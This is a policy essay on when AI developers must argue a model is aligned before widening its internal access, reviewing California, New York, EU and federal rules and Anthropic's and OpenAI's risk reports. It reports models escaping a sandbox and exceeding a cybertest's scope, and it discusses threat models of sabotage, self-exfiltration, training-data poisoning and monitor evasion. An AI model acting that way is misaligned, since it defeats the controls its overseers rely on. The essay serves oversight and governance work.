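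A checkpoint is a greater burden the longer it lasts and the more often new models arrive. Suppose a company has a new frontier model every 60 days. A 24-hour review would take up less than 2 percent of the time before the next model arrives, which is hard to object to, but a 14-day wait would take up almost a quarter.

But researchers need much less access to study a model than to use it for their work. They can usually test whether a model deceives people in an isolated environment, which is also how OpenAI runs its escape tests. If a checkpoint applies only when a model gets wider access, this work can begin at once. Anthropic's 14-day wait is even narrower, because it covers only capabilities research. If safety researchers can use the model during the wait, they get a head start.

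The difficult case is a model that works as a safety researcher, with permission to change tests and monitoring code. An exemption for safety work would be most dangerous here. Stix and colleagues worry that a company could unknowingly replace its safety researchers with a scheming system. The exemption would also be hard to enforce, since an agent that is good at building safety experiments can build other experiments with the same tools. A company that wants a model to do this work should have to argue that the model is aligned, even if this delays some useful research.

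Accidents cause delays too. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model got limited internet access. That pause lasted almost as long as Anthropic's wait. Nobody knows how many such pauses a good checkpoint would prevent, so this doesn't prove that checkpoints save time overall. Still, the risk of delay is a better reason to keep checkpoints short and limit them to particular kinds of access than to do without them.

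### When testing becomes deployment

A rule that applies before internal deployment has to specify when internal deployment begins. Stix and colleagues define it as making a system available for access or use exclusively within the company that developed it. Kwon and Casper's definition is stricter, requiring the system to be working, performing tasks and generating value. Buhl and colleagues define deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, and note that it comes in many types and degrees. OpenAI instead asks whether the model has left the isolated research environment.

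The choice of test affects some large projects. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company gave this as an example of the research stage. Most people would call this real work because the agents were solving a real problem. The table applies each test to that kind of project and to two simpler cases.

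| Test for internal deployment | Staff question a model in a sandbox | 10,000 sandboxed agents solve a math problem | Five engineers use a model on live company code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available inside the company (Stix and colleagues) | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Working and generating value (Kwon and Casper) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside the isolated environment (OpenAI) | No | No | Yes |
| Large-scale internal use (Google DeepMind) | No | Unclear | Probably not |

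OpenAI's test is the easiest to check, because engineers know whether a model is connected to live systems, whereas people can disagree about whether a task is useful enough to count as real work. It also follows the risk more closely as long as the model stays isolated, but isolation sometimes fails. During one OpenAI evaluation, a model found a hole in its sandbox within an hour and posted its work on a public website, where other people used it. The model had affected people outside the company while it still counted as in research under OpenAI's test.

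Google DeepMind's condition has a different weakness because it depends on large-scale deployment. A model that changes training code for only five engineers would not meet it, but could do serious damage. The number of users matters much less when one user gives the model a great deal of access than when each gives it a little.

No definition can fully separate testing from deployment, because developers discover some failures only by using a model. In 2026, OpenAI gave a small group of staff monitored access to a model that can work by itself for very long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended access. Engineers turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions over longer tasks. They also built a monitor that evaluates a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately.

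OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. The replay was a modest test, because it covered only a small set of situations and a model doesn't necessarily repeat its behavior when someone recreates the conditions imperfectly.

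OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of internal deployment as one of the company's ways of measuring alignment, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. A rule that required a complete alignment case before any internal use would therefore demand evidence that the developer can't yet have. But if the developer makes no argument beforehand, it tests the model's alignment on its own staff and systems.

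A developer could deal with this by making the argument in two steps. For a short trial with few users, narrow permissions and close monitoring, it would need to argue only that the model couldn't do lasting damage before someone stopped it, which is mostly an argument about access. The developer would have to make the full alignment case before widening access, and that case would have to account for whatever went wrong in the trial. OpenAI roughly followed this order with its long-running model, although it rebuilt its safeguards only after the trial had gone wrong.

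The developer would have to set the trial's limits in advance, including who can use the model, what it can reach and when the trial ends. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems lack the fixed versions and release dates of public products. Staff keep fine-tuning them and connecting them to other systems, so a single review when the model leaves the sandbox is soon out of date. If a trial has no end date and nobody counts the new connections, it can turn into ordinary use without anyone deciding that it should.

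## What the law requires for internal use

The checkpoints that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind apply before staff use a new model are voluntary. Laws in California and the European Union cover some internal use, a New York law will do so from January 1, 2027, and a bill in Congress would add federal rules. None of the four requires an alignment case. They mostly require developers to assess risks and report on them, and only the European rules make new access a reason to reassess a model.

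The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, became law on September 29, 2025. It took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), which also lists an Illinois law that takes effect in 2027.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, that repeal and replace the original text. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the amendments align the act with California's law.

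The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and a Code of Practice adds detail for companies that sign it. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a US federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025.

| | California | New York | EU Act and Code | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does internal use set off a duty? | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, but hard to enforce |
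| Does the model's access matter? | No | No | Yes | No |
| What must the developer produce? | A framework and summaries of risk assessments | The same, plus a registration | A framework, and a detailed report for models on the market | Code, data and weights on request |
| Who sees it? | The public sees the framework, a state office the summaries | The same | Regulators, plus a public summary of the framework | The Department of Energy |
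| When must the developer update it? | Framework reviewed yearly, summaries usually quarterly | The same | When the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold | When the department asks |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 places its main duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The law uses training compute as a proxy for capability. It doesn't cover models below the compute threshold, however much access they have.

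The company must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects. One is how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Another is how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The framework must also cover how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer "by internal or external parties". That clause comes closest to regulating access, but "parties" presumably means people and organizations, not models.

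The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of "catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. The office must restrict who can read them, and they are exempt from public records requests. The law requires a public report on a model only when the company deploys it, which means making it available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company doesn't need one.

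SB 53 doesn't set a standard for how convincing any of this has to be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from shortly before the bill became law, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". It also lists the concessions legislators had made to opponents. They had dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models, and had cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

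A framework binds the company that wrote it. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework, or that makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The risk of a lawsuit gives companies some reason to promise little in their frameworks.

The duty to report incidents may be more useful, because it doesn't depend on how much a company uses a model. A developer must report within 15 days if a model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The duty applies even if nobody is hurt, but not if the behavior occurs in a test designed to bring it out. The report must state whether the incident involved internal use. However, the developer can report deception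 only after noticing it, and by then the model has already had the access.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is also a poor fit for slow sabotage. The harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". If a model gave its successor a hidden aim, the disaster might come years later and involve a different model. Lawyers could dispute whether that was a single incident and which model it involved.

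### How much use is "extensive"?

SB 53 doesn't define "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that the word could refer to how long or how heavily a company uses a model, how closely staff have integrated it with other systems, or how far they rely on its output. If 2,000 employees use a new model to tidy up their emails, the use is extensive by number of users, but if five engineers let the model edit the training code, the use is extensive only if integration counts. As with Google DeepMind's "large-scale" condition, the ordinary meaning of the word fits the email case better, even though the training code case is more dangerous.

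The word "extensively" appears only in the law's clause about reviewing assessments before a decision. The clause on managing the risks of internal use has no such condition, and neither does the duty to send summaries, so a company that used a model lightly would still have to do both. Kwon and Casper treat "extensively" as the threshold for the law's duties on internal use in general, which makes the law seem slightly weaker than it is.

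Still, of these duties, only the review before a decision clearly comes before staff start to rely on a model. If California wanted to require an alignment case, that review would be the natural place for it, but companies can't tell from the law when the review is due.

A company could define "extensively" in its own framework, and the state could then hold it to that definition. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, with the first set due by January 1, 2027, but only for three terms, and "extensively" isn't one of them. New York's regulator can write rules under the RAISE Act, so it could settle the word's meaning there.

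The law requires a company only to describe how it assesses and manages the risk that a model will circumvent oversight, for example by disabling a monitor or hiding its work from reviewers. An alignment case argues that the model will not behave this way, but a company could meet the requirement by describing its sandboxes and monitors, without making any argument about the model's aims. That might be enough for a model in a sandbox, but it is much less reassuring when the model has permission to edit the monitoring code.

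### New York's stricter copy

The amended RAISE Act repeats California's clauses on internal use almost word for word, including "extensively", but the duties around them are somewhat stricter. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. A company that wants to send its summaries less often than every three months needs the state's agreement. A company has 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days, to report an incident once it has good reason to believe one occurred. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

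New York also requires large developers to register. They may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which they must renew at least every two years. The rule covers development, so a company can't avoid it by keeping its models internal. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but doesn't list its models. The Act also applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so it wouldn't cover an internal model that a company trained and ran entirely in other states.

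New York is still hiring staff to enforce these requirements. Its oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened its registration portal on November 10, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate enforcement unit, which was still hiring (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

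Some legislators already want the law to require more. In May, State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill that would have third parties verify that developers comply, and it went to committee, according to the bill tracker Smith Moses (2026). By October, he and a colleague were proposing to go beyond the RAISE Act, PYMNTS reported in *New York Bill Would Raise AI Safety Regulations* (2026).

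### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

European lawmakers wrote the EU AI Act mainly for products, so it doesn't obviously cover a model that only its developer uses. Kwon and Casper, who examined the rules as they stood in January 2026, think they usually do cover such models. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use". An internal coding agent seems to qualify.

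The duties for general-purpose models refer only to "placing on the market". But under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a company's own model "should be considered to be placed on the market" if the company builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Companies rarely use a model for real work without building it into a system, so most internal models would count as placed on the market.

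But the same recital makes an exception for a model that a company uses for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could claim this exception for its coding agents, but an agent that helps build the next commercial model is arguably essential to a product. Both readings are plausible, and a recital only guides interpretation.

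The Act also exempts systems that a company builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Kwon and Casper read this narrowly. A model that researchers build to study deception would be exempt, but one that speeds up work on commercial models would not.

Companies that sign the Code of Practice must assess and reduce risks "along the entire model lifecycle", with new evaluations when a model passes certain points in training compute, inference compute or affordances. They must also update their report on a model when its capabilities change materially, and the Code gives "access to additional tools" as an example. Sharkey and colleagues would call this a change in contextual capabilities, since the model itself may be the same. An engineer could therefore trigger a duty to update the report just by connecting a model to a new system.

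That report also comes closest to an alignment case. The company must justify accepting the model's risks, and must revisit that justification if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has "materially undermined" it. But the company sets its own risk tiers and its own criteria for what is acceptable, and it may be able to rely on containment or the model's lack of ability instead of alignment.

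Regulators may never see such a report for an internal model. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company owes the report only when it places a model on the market, and that for purely internal systems regulators mainly get the framework, a "high-level description" of the company's processes. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97. If building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the company should owe the detailed report too.

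### The federal bill

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act refers to misalignment more directly than the state laws do. It would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI systems for "scheming behavior" and for their potential to "exceed human oversight or operational control". Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights "on request". Because the government would do the evaluating, developers wouldn't have to write their own argument that their models are aligned.

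The bill covers companies that develop advanced systems for use "in interstate or foreign commerce", which arguably includes systems that automate a company's own research. A company that didn't cooperate could not deploy its system, but "deploy" means giving access "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban wouldn't affect a company that kept its system to itself. Kwon and Casper think a company could run a very capable internal system for years in violation of the bill, and that nobody would find out until an employee spoke up or the company released the system.

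### Three gaps

Kwon and Casper group the weaknesses of these rules into three gaps. One is unclear scope, which covers most of the problems described so far, including the word "extensively", the research exemption and narrow definitions of deployment.

Another gap is that the rules require assessments at fixed moments, while internal systems keep changing. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a system in January, then retrains it a little every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March it may be a very different system, but the company owes no new disclosure if it judged each change too small to matter. The company must eventually send the state a summary, which may be out of date when it arrives. One assessed system can also become several as different teams adapt copies for their own purposes.

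The EU's approach is better here because a change can trigger the duty at any time, but the company still decides which changes are material. If it ignores any change that makes a system less than 10 percent more capable, ten changes of 5 percent each would make the system more than 60 percent more capable without requiring an update. A regulator could fix this by having companies compare each version with the last one they assessed. It could treat access the same way by counting every permission added since that assessment.

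Regulators also can't ask for details of an internal system they don't know exists. California has no register of developers, and New York's doesn't show what developers run internally. Both states receive summaries without the test results behind them, and neither can independently check the summaries.

Employee reports could fill some of this gap. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who report catastrophic risks, but only if those staff are responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw an agent misuse its permissions would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

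New York's office may pass summaries of internal risk assessments to other government bodies. A similar clause in California's law mentions only incident reports and reports from employees. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would spread the information further but would not make it more reliable.

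Kwon and Casper consider, as one remedy, a legal duty that could begin when a system does important work that the company relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure, or runs with reduced safeguards, whatever the company calls it. They worry that regulators would have to take the company's word for all this. They also mention limiting the total compute a system uses while running, which is easier to verify but may not track risk well. Access seems more promising than they suggest, because companies already keep records of which accounts can write to which systems, though somebody outside the company would still need the right to look at those records.

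### What OpenAI made of these laws

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. It doesn't mention the RAISE Act.

OpenAI's framework applies to released models and "in some cases internally with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". OpenAI doesn't specify which cases. The wording also looks narrower than SB 53, which requires a framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. For example, an employee might use a model without safeguards to help make a biological weapon, which is a risk from internal use even if the model does exactly what the employee asks.

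For the models it does cover, OpenAI writes down why it considers the risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. It measures loss of control in three tiers. In the second tier, a model works about as well as an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. In the third, it surpasses the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is escaping human control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. All three describe what a model can do, regardless of what access OpenAI has given it.

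OpenAI does consider access when deciding whether to revise its reasoning. For models under the EU Act, it will update its report if it has reason to think that the basis for accepting the risks no longer holds, such as when "the model's use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". This is the clearest access trigger in the document, though it only leads to revising an existing report. OpenAI also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can skip the update if, among other things, it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This exception is reasonable for customers who will move to the new model, but less so if the old one keeps its permissions inside the company.

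SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its own frontier AI framework. OpenAI has designated its governance framework as the one that applies under the law, and keeps its Preparedness Framework, which in places goes further than the law requires, as a separate document. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was based on the Preparedness Framework. Such a complaint is harder to bring if the broken promise appears only in that document, although OpenAI could still be liable for misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. The governance framework also doesn't include the safety review that OpenAI introduced in November for models moving into staff use.

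OpenAI's written justification already has to cover loss of control and state when the justification would no longer hold. To turn this into an alignment case, OpenAI would also need to argue from evidence about the model's aims, do so for every internal model with wide access, and finish the case before granting that access. No law yet requires these additions.

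## What the developer must argue once access is wide

A developer can argue that a model lacks the ability to cause a given harm, that its access does not allow the harm, or that it is not disposed to cause the harm. Only the last argument is about alignment. The first two could hold even for a model with terrible aims, so a developer that can't tell what its model's aims are will naturally start with those two arguments.

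The claim about access covers everything that would stop a model from causing harm if it were able to and aimed to, including people or software that would notice and step in. This claim weakens as soon as the developer widens the model's access. The claim about ability weakens too, even though the model is the same, because causing harm usually takes less skill when the model can reach its target directly. The developer also needs more evidence about the model's aims, even though wider access may not change them, because the model will meet situations that no test covered.

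A gain in capability can weaken all three claims at once. A more capable model can do more harm and has a better chance of persuading people to let it past restrictions. It may also recognize when someone is testing it, which makes its good behavior in tests less informative.

### One coding agent at three levels of access

In a hypothetical example involving a coding agent, the harm is a hidden flaw in the training code that gives the company's next model a dangerous aim. At first, the agent reads code in a sandbox and suggests changes as text, which engineers can copy in by hand. Later it edits the shared code, but an engineer must approve each edit. Finally, it merges its own edits and launches training runs.

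| Access | It could not do it | Its access does not allow it | It would not do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests changes | It would need to write a flaw that an engineer copies in without noticing | Strong, since nothing changes unless an engineer acts | Adds little |
| Edits with approval | It would need to write a flaw that gets through review | Only as good as the reviewers | A useful backup |
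| Merges and trains alone | It would only need to avoid notice afterward | Weak, since only later monitoring remains | Carries most of the case |

The developer could write a short case that hardly mentions the agent's aims at the lowest level of access, but at the highest level the case depends mainly on them. Ordinary testing is a poor way to establish what those aims are.

Suppose the developer runs 3,000 tests that closely resemble real work and sees no sabotage. A standard statistical rule gives 95 percent confidence that the true rate of sabotage is below about one in 1,000 tasks. If the agent only suggests changes and does 10,000 tasks a year, the results are consistent with up to about 10 sabotage attempts a year. That limit rises to about 100 if it does 100,000 tasks a year with approval, and to about 1,000 if it does a million alone.

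If the developer will accept one successful attempt per century, the limits on the agent's ability and access must stop all but one in 1,000 attempts at the lowest level, one in 10,000 at the middle level, and one in 100,000 at the highest. Protection therefore has to be strongest at the highest level, where the limits on access provide the least. More tests would help only if the agent couldn't tell them from real work. The developer also needs other kinds of evidence, such as how it trained the model and what researchers find when they examine the model's internal workings.

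### The argument Anthropic recommends

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends an argument against sabotage for high-stakes settings, which would probably combine some of four elements. Two of them, restrictions on the model (including code review) and monitoring of its behavior, support the claim about access. The third, tests of whether the model could carry out sabotage undetected, supports the claim about ability. Only the fourth, evidence that the model doesn't tend to deceive, manipulate or sabotage its users, concerns alignment.

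Anthropic also concedes that an early case may be "relatively simple and rely heavily on capability limitations" if the duty begins when the risk is merely plausible. A model meets that threshold only if it could plausibly carry out the sabotage, but this is a low bar, so its limitations can still support the case. For example, a developer might be unable to rule out that a model could hide a flaw in training code, yet have good evidence that it would usually fail.

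The concession is reasonable for a model with moderate access but riskier when access is wide, because a model that usually fails may get many attempts. A developer that relies on this kind of argument should therefore state how much access the argument assumes and how soon a more capable model would make it useless.

At its higher threshold for automated research, Anthropic recommends the same ingredients "to a greater degree", along with an argument that nobody has trained the models to have dangerous goals, on purpose or by accident. By then, AI systems might be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, so Anthropic wants the developer to consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

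Anthropic has published several documents that make this kind of argument. It calls them risk reports or sabotage reports, because "safety case" suggests a rigor that AI safety hasn't reached. The table compares the first with two from 2026.

| Report | Models and uses | Routes to harm | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, used inside and outside Anthropic | Nine | Very low, but not fully negligible |
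| Sabotage report, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, used in organizations that give it powerful access | Eight | Very low, but not negligible |
| Risk report, August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, used inside and outside Anthropic | Eight | Low |

### The pilot report

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for duties that Anthropic's policy might later impose. They had planned three largely independent arguments, so that if one failed, the others would still stand. These arguments correspond closely to the claims about ability, access and disposition. Bowman (2025) explains in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* why this plan didn't work.

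The argument from ability was already "pretty dubious", because without monitoring the models could do "a lot of quite scary things". The argument from alignment almost worked. Bowman was fairly convinced that the models had no hidden malign intentions, but couldn't rule out that something in a conversation might, in rare cases, push a model out of its usual character. If that happened while the model had powerful access, a single session might be enough to cause serious harm. The argument that people would notice and intervene depended on monitoring that no leading company had fully built. More monitoring also meant less privacy, and people might still respond too slowly.

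The team instead listed nine routes to catastrophe, each defined by the key action a model would have to take, such as tampering with safety experiments, stealing its own weights or sabotaging decisions in a government. Anthropic (2025) focused on use inside the company itself or inside a major government, where a model could do the most damage. The team then defended a few dozen small claims about the model's behavior and the safeguards, and used them to argue that the risk was low for each route. The argument was more reassuring about long schemes, which a model has to keep hidden throughout, than about single harmful acts.

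The team spent most of its effort finding out who would see it if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how quickly anyone would respond, which meant talking to hundreds of people. They also discovered a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking, though it mattered for two or three of the nine routes. Writing an argument about access can therefore be useful even if the argument doesn't persuade anyone, because it forces a company to find out what access a model has.

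The pilot took about six months. Opus 4 came out in May 2025, so people used it for most of that time without a finished case. Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team and METR reviewed the report. Both could read the text that Anthropic redacted from the public version, and METR could ask for information from many parts of the company. According to Bowman, the internal team disagreed with some of the framing and METR with some details, but both accepted that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also extended its conclusion to future models within a specified scope. This saves work, but the scope then has to cover access as well as ability. Otherwise, the old conclusion could be applied to a later model with many new permissions.

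### Claude Opus 4.6 and the evidence from public use

In its February 2026 sabotage report, Anthropic based its account of the danger on access. It was concerned that a model with powerful affordances inside an organization might use them to tamper with the organization's systems or decisions. The risk would be higher where the model worked with little human oversight.

Anthropic's tests had found limited misbehavior in particular contexts but no coherent dangerous goals. Anthropic also argued that earlier models and the incentives in training gave it little reason to expect such goals. It claimed that the model couldn't have undermined the tests, partly because the model was unreliable at complex tasks. The argument about the model's disposition therefore depended on an argument about its ability. If a later model becomes reliable enough to fool the tests, the developer can no longer rely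 on either argument.

METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its confidence came partly from the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

A developer doesn't have that evidence when it first gives a model wide access inside the company. Even later, public use is only a partial substitute, because customers rarely give a model the chance to edit the code that trains its successor. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR likewise accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but not its argument. The weak arguments did little harm in these cases because other evidence supported the conclusions. There may be much less of that other evidence for a model that is never released.

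Anthropic revised its assessment in April for Claude Mythos Preview. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) put the risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models", and examined how well the model could keep secrets and reason without showing its work. Three days later, Anthropic made a small correction, explaining that its adversarial testing had covered only one key part of the monitoring system. A reader who relied on the original would have thought the claim about access was stronger than it was.

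### The August 2026 report

The August report covers Anthropic's models as of July 15, 2026, including Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not plan to release the model. Public use therefore couldn't provide reassurance about Model 2.

Six of the eight routes to harm begin inside an AI company's systems. A model might hold back effort on safety research, undermine particular projects, put hidden weaknesses into code, poison a successor's training data, copy itself out of the company, or keep running inside it without authorization. The other two involve similar interference at other AI developers and in major governments.

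Anthropic defines misalignment narrowly. It occurs when a computation inside a model influences the output, or plausibly could, and a fully informed, reasonable person would consider that computation unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has published for its models. An honest mistake doesn't count, even if it causes severe harm. Misalignment is "pervasive" if it appears across a broad range of situations, so that testing should reveal it, and "context-dependent" if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss.

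Anthropic then divides the risk into three parts: misalignment it already has reason to think exists, unknown pervasive misalignment, and unknown context-dependent misalignment. For each part it uses the same formula:

Risk = probability of the misalignment × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The probability depends on the model's disposition, the expected harm depends on its ability and access, and the last term depends on access and monitoring. The formula is true by definition, but it shows which claim the developer must rely on in each case. For known misalignment, the probability is already high, so Anthropic argues that the harm would be small and that safeguards would probably limit it. For unknown pervasive misalignment, Anthropic thinks safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to help, so it relies mostly on arguing that such misalignment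 is very unlikely.

The evidence for that low probability comes from earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the training of the models themselves, and alignment tests. But much of it depends on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving signs. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. It also notes, as limitations, that models might have stronger covert capabilities and recognize tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities might change suddenly with scale.

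Anthropic reasoned that these claims implied a "very low" risk, but it rated the risk "low" because recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. It kept that rating in a later assessment of Claude Fable 5.1. Raising the rating is a sensible way to account for doubt about an argument, but Anthropic doesn't define how much riskier "low" is than "very low", so readers can't tell how much it allowed for that doubt.

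The blogger Mowshowitz agrees that the overall risk is low but disputes several steps in the argument. He thinks the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment is not very reassuring, because a model might be misaligned specifically when it is confident nobody is testing it, or when it has enough power to gain a great deal. Wide access could create the second context, and a model might behave well in every test because none of them gave it much to gain by misbehaving.

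He also objects to the claim that the eight routes cover the danger well enough. The people who chose the routes also designed the defenses against them, so success against them is weaker evidence that the defenses would stop a route nobody thought of. A developer could partly answer this by having outsiders propose routes after it has finished its safeguards. He doubts that safeguards would limit the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment, since such misalignment would already have escaped notice.

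Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says they questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report, whereas METR had been able to question Anthropic about the pilot. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR's conclusions did not change.

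Anthropic's policy gives reviewers more freedom when an external review is mandatory. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. The models in August had access to more of the company's work than Opus 4 did a year earlier, so an outside check of the claims about access would have been more valuable. A reviewer who only reads the developer's report can find gaps in its reasoning but can't verify the permissions it describes.

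### What safety engineers would do differently

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) raise a more basic objection to alignment safety cases: AI researchers have borrowed the name from safety engineering without much of the practice. Researchers such as Buhl and colleagues justify safety cases partly by their use in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification works only if AI researchers also adopt the methods that made safety cases useful in those industries.

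In those industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design, and revise it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers mostly write theirs at the end, to justify a decision to deploy. They compare this to aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made decisions throughout development to reduce the danger. Tests are only one step in showing that an engine is safe. A developer that only tests a finished AI model and finds nothing wrong has shown much less than the engine's makers have.

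Feakins and colleagues also criticize the arguments in some AI safety cases. One published sketch gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but does not explain why that evidence is enough. They also criticize other researchers for implying that a company's culture and training matter only for weak systems. They think a very capable system may need a careful organization around it even more, because it is harder to understand. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a bad safety case that becomes an exercise in approving what a company had already decided to do.

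The criticism partly fits Anthropic's reports. Much of their argument about the models' aims is that Anthropic looked for dangerous goals and didn't find them. But Anthropic also examines how it trained its models, and its policy requires each risk report to review internal deployments since the previous report and disclose noteworthy changes in safeguards. OpenAI has proposed requiring safety documentation before a training run continues, which would move the argument even earlier.

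Engineers know a good deal about why a turbine blade holds together, but nobody can yet design a model's aims in that way. The comparison with engines is therefore also limited, because a record of careful training decisions can't provide the same assurance. The criticism is strongest for the claim about access, because people do design an agent's access. They choose which files it can change and who approves its work, and they can analyze the dangers first. If Anthropic had done this for Opus 4 from the start, it might have found the file permissions problem before people used the model.

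### When new access should reopen a case

Under Anthropic's policy, when a risk report describes a safeguard, the company will either keep to the description or report noteworthy changes, usually in a later report that could be up to six months away. The 30-day deadline for riskier internal models could force an earlier analysis, but an engineer who grants one more permission may not realize that it affects the risk.

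A better arrangement would be for each case to list the facts about access that its claims rely on. Anyone who wanted to change one of those facts would have to reopen the relevant part of the case first. The developer should do this in at least these situations:

- **New reach:** The model gains access that the case assumed it lacked, such as the ability to change training code or read its own weights.
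- **Fewer checks:** Someone removes a check the case counted on, such as approval before the model merges its changes.
- **More work:** The model does far more tasks than the case assumed. In the coding example, ten times as many tasks required safeguards ten times as strong.
- **Higher stakes:** The model keeps the same access but moves to a setting where the same act would do more damage.
- **A new model:** A more capable model takes over the permissions that the case justified for an older one.

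Some new connections shouldn't reopen the developer's case that a model is aligned. For example, if a coding agent gains permission to read the company's lunch menu, the developer doesn't need to reconsider whether the agent can sabotage a training run. Removing access usually shouldn't reopen the case either, unless the access belonged to a monitor that the case relied on. But the developer should consider the combined effect of small grants of access.

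Reopening a case also has to be quick, because a company that needs six months each time will be tempted to call every change minor. Anthropic organizes its case by routes to harm, which helps. If an agent gains write access to training data, its developer can revisit the route of poisoning a successor's data, along with any routes that share the same evidence, and may not need to revisit the analysis of government use. Bowman expected later reports to go faster because they could build on the pilot.

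New evidence about a model can undermine a case even when access stays the same. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken actions beyond the intended scope of a cybersecurity test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in October, about two months after the risk report that covered the model. When such behavior contradicts a claim about the model's disposition, the developer should recheck that claim without waiting for the next scheduled report.

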